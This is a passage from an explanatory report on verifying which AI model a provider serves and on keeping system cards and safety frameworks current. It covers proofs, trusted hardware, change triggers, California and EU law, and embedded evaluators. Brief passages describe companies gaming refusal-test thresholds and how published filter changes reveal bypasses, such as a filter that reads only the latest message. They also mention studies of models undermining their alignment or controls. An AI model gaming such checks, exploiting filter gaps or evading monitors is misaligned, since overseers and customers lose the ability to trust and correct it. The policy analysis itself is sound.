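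Such proofs still take a long time to produce. *zkComposer* (2026) reports a test of an earlier system, zkGPT, on a machine with 192 processor cores. The model took 94.55 milliseconds to write 64 tokens, and the proof took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes in its review of the field that another system, zkLLM, can produce a proof for a model with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. No chat service could make its customers wait that long, but an auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample of replies afterward, as long as the provider didn't know in advance which ones the auditor would choose.

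The proofs also require exact arithmetic. Language models normally use rounded decimals, so their results vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, and one different token can change the rest of the reply. The provider would therefore have to serve a version that uses only whole numbers. Rounding a model's weights can change how often it refuses, as the quantization experiments showed, so the developer would need to run its safety tests on that version too.

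Trusted hardware is much faster. The processor signs a statement about the software it is running, using a key that the operator should not be able to extract. In *KNOX* (2026), the signature covers the weights, the input and the output. A separate record shows that an agent's proposed action passed every relevant safety check before the tool ran. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) adds the system prompt to the signed record, along with the verdict of a second model that checks replies for leaks of private data. These designs are more useful for safeguard claims than a proof about the weights alone, because they cover some of the parts around the model. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider.

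A customer has far fewer options without the company's cooperation. *From Models to Services* includes only one method that a customer can use alone to check which model is answering. This method, model equality testing, compares replies from the API with replies from a trusted copy of the weights. With an average of ten replies per prompt, it detected the typical distortion 77.4% of the time. Nobody outside the company has a trusted copy of a closed model, so customers can only compare its replies with earlier ones, as in the monitoring studies described above.

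Even a perfect proof would show only that the served model matches the commitment, not that the developer ran its safety tests on that model. The developer could show this too by running the tests through the same system and publishing the proofs with the scores.

### A system card with a version history

Precise identifiers are of little use if nobody updates the text that accompanies them. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "hazard-aware" system card that is updated as the product changes. It would list known hazards, the safeguard against each one, and every fix. Each hazard would have a public number, much as security flaws in ordinary software do.

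The worked example is an invented health chatbot. Users discover that it gives dangerous medical advice when asked about celebrity wellness trends. The company records the problem as hazard ASH-2025-0142, makes a guardrail model more sensitive to celebrity names, and adds a line to the system prompt. It then publishes version 1.3 of the card, which identifies the hazard and the three sections that changed.

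A reader of this history could tell that an evaluation from June describes a chatbot with a different guardrail. But the history leaves out information that readers need. According to the entry for version 1.2, the company adjusted the model's parameters to make it faster, and "No safety components were affected." The entry doesn't mention a safety test, so readers can't tell whether anyone checked. The engineer who sped up the chemistry filter might have written something similar in good faith. The history also jumps from version 1.0 to 1.2 without explaining what happened to 1.1.

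Keeping a card like this up to date takes work, and engineers may see it as an obstacle. Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat propose automating most of it. Whenever the company builds a new version of the product, software would collect the model version, guardrail settings, test results and open hazards from the company's records, then sign the card and publish it in formats for people and machines. The company could also automatically block a release if a hazard had no recorded mitigation or if the guardrail had gone back to an older version.

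Red Hat has published sample code, but the paper doesn't test whether such cards stay accurate in practice. Automation should work well for version numbers and settings. It can't determine whether a faster model is still safe, and it wouldn't detect a change that another company makes to a hosted model between builds.

### Linking the text to the code

Bhat and colleagues, whose audit of model documents appears earlier, also built DocML, a tool that helps people maintain these documents. It works inside the notebooks where data scientists write and run code. It keeps the model card in the same file as the code and links sections of the card to the code they describe. For example, someone reading about how the developer cleaned the data can jump to the relevant lines.

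The researchers tested the tool with 16 people, half of whom had access to it. They gave each participant a notebook and a model card that did not match in three places, without mentioning the errors. Participants had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and improve the documentation, then another 20 to build a new model and document it.

The tool did not help people correct the errors. The eight who had it fixed 9 of a possible 24, and the eight without it fixed 10. In the DocML group, seven people fixed one error each. The eighth fixed two, but had a technical problem and couldn't use the tool until near the end.

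DocML helped in other ways. Six of the eight people without it corrected the model card but left the old text in the notebook, which created a new inconsistency. Most of those with the tool kept the two in agreement. Several people without the tool scrolled back and forth looking for the relevant code. Three people with the tool wrote about ethical issues, and nobody without it did.

The study had too few participants and was too short to show how the tool would perform over months of updates. The result is still plausible, because a link shows where to look, but somebody has to notice that the text is wrong. An automatic test attached to the same sentence would be more likely to catch the error.

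### When a change should lead to action

Developers change their systems constantly, so requiring a full evaluation after every edit would be unworkable. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with a different consequence.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in benchmark scores or in refusals on a fixed set of requests, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
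| Drift | Replies to a large set of prompts change by more than a set amount | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, a filter, routing, search, tools, the tokenizer or the computing budget for replies | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger would have applied to the chemistry filter on the day the engineer changed its setting, before anyone knew the effect. If tests then showed that refusals had fallen from 97% to 91%, the capability trigger might have applied as well. Improvements also require disclosure, so if Google did add a biology filter to Gemini between the two BioTIER tests, it would have had to disclose the filter.

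Abraham and Bucknall offer the scheme as an illustration and don't settle the thresholds. They expect companies to object to the expense, the extra exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility, but point out that makers of aircraft, drugs and medical devices already follow similar rules. The work required would depend heavily on the details, and could range from logging a new filter setting to repeating every dangerous-capability test. Requiring the tests before any change goes live could also do harm, because a developer might have to leave a known jailbreak open while waiting for the results. It would be better to let the developer fix the problem first and test afterward.

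Companies could also game the thresholds. A developer that knows which requests set off the capability trigger can keep its refusals on those requests nearly constant while its refusals on other requests get worse. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the requests regularly or giving qualified outsiders a secret set, but admit that neither would fully solve the problem. The component trigger is harder to game because it doesn't depend on a score, but a company could still hide one important change among hundreds of trivial ones.

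The proposal would also legally protect researchers who test models in good faith, since many companies' terms discourage such testing. The proposal doesn't cover models that anyone can download and modify, because no single provider controls how people run them.

### Listing every material change

Zhu proposes a similar duty for safety frameworks. A developer would have to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthened or weakened the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to list the footnote about distilled and fine-tuned models, which its twelve-item changelog left out.

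This should take very little work, because the company already has both versions and a language model can produce a first draft of the list. The harder problem is that a company could comply in form only, by publishing a marked-up copy that shows hundreds of edits without identifying the important ones.

Zhu acknowledges this danger, but also writes that a marked-up copy would satisfy the duty "mechanically". These positions are hard to reconcile, because the one marked-up copy Zhu checked in full did not show the direction of two of its five material changes. If the duty includes stating the direction of each change, a marked-up copy alone should not be enough.

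### Information that helps attackers

A public list of changes to a filter could also help attackers find its weaknesses. For example, an attacker who reads that the chemistry filter now checks only the latest message can easily work out how to get around it.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose that developers publish a system's design, test methods and main hazards, but share filter thresholds, test prompts and exact ways around a safeguard only through trusted channels. They argue that open-source software became more secure when anyone could inspect it, partly because people fixed flaws sooner.

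The comparison is weaker for hosted AI systems, since outsiders who find a flaw in someone else's filter can't repair it, but the division is still sensible. The chemistry developer could write, "On May 3 we changed how the input filter reads conversations, and English refusals on our list fell from 97% to 91%." That would give customers the information they need without revealing the method. It would also reveal that the filter has become weaker, but a determined attacker would probably have discovered that anyway. The developer could give the full details to a regulator and publish a hash of them, so that it couldn't rewrite the record later.

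### What the law requires

Laws in California and the European Union already require updates to some safety documents, but the rules are firmer for frameworks than for descriptions of particular safeguards.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Zhu, a large developer that makes a material modification to its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. The law doesn't define "material modification", and a justification can explain why a framework changed without listing what changed.

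For each new frontier model, or substantially modified version of an old one, SB 53 requires the developer to publish a transparency report at deployment, which it can include in the system card. This duty arises at release, so a company that weakens a filter around an unchanged model may not have to publish anything. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. That might cover an outdated claim about a biology filter, but the case would be harder if the claim was true when the company published it.

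Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Zhu reports that signatories must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, explain in a changelog how and why each update changed the framework, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The AI Office therefore receives the texts it would need to look for silent revisions itself.

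The Code also covers safeguards. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk, and the report includes the measures they use to reduce that risk. They must update it if they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. Of these rules, this one comes closest to a duty to keep safeguard descriptions current, but the full report goes to the regulator, not to customers.

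The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date, along with the information they give to companies that build on their models. That information must cover the model's capabilities and limitations. The Act does not specify how many days providers have to make these updates.

Abraham and Bucknall criticize the European rules for relying on terms such as "material" and "substantial" without tying them to measured behavior. The European Commission's guidelines include a threshold based on computing power, but it applies mainly to fine-tuning. Introducing a new system prompt or filter setting takes almost no computing power, so it would never reach such a threshold.

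There is no sign yet that the Californian duty has made developers' accounts more complete. By Zhu's strict measure, developers did not fully announce 60% of material changes in three revisions finished before SB 53 took effect, and 67% in five finished afterward. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect, but a duty to justify changes was never likely to make developers list them all.

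### Assessors inside the companies

People with access to a company's records could check much of what outsiders can't. Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices, and the company cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

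Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published a month earlier, describes the role more fully. Accenture, a consulting firm, will test models and their safeguards. Embedded evaluators in general can talk to employees, follow decisions about deployment, report incidents and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments. Checking those commitments could include comparing a system card with the filters in use, though nobody has yet set standards for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

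METR has already shown why it is useful to read the private records. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR compared this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic conceded that the overall figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was not clearly false, but only someone with access to the private report could see how much uncertainty it left out.

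OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names four assessors: METR, Goodfire, and the AI evaluation groups Apollo Research and Transluce. They will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Two of the assessors have described their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. They will look at training, evaluations and internal use, and at whether a monitor could detect the relevant reasoning. OpenAI has agreed to let them explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work, so readers should be able to judge how much weight to give a favorable report.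 Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, with findings for the company and the public.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the program falls short of that promise.

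Apollo and Transluce plan to examine how models behave and how well OpenAI tests them. That could expose misleading claims about alignment, but it differs from checking that customers are getting the system described in the card. Both projects are also short, so if OpenAI changed a filter after Transluce left, customers would again have to rely on the company to tell them.
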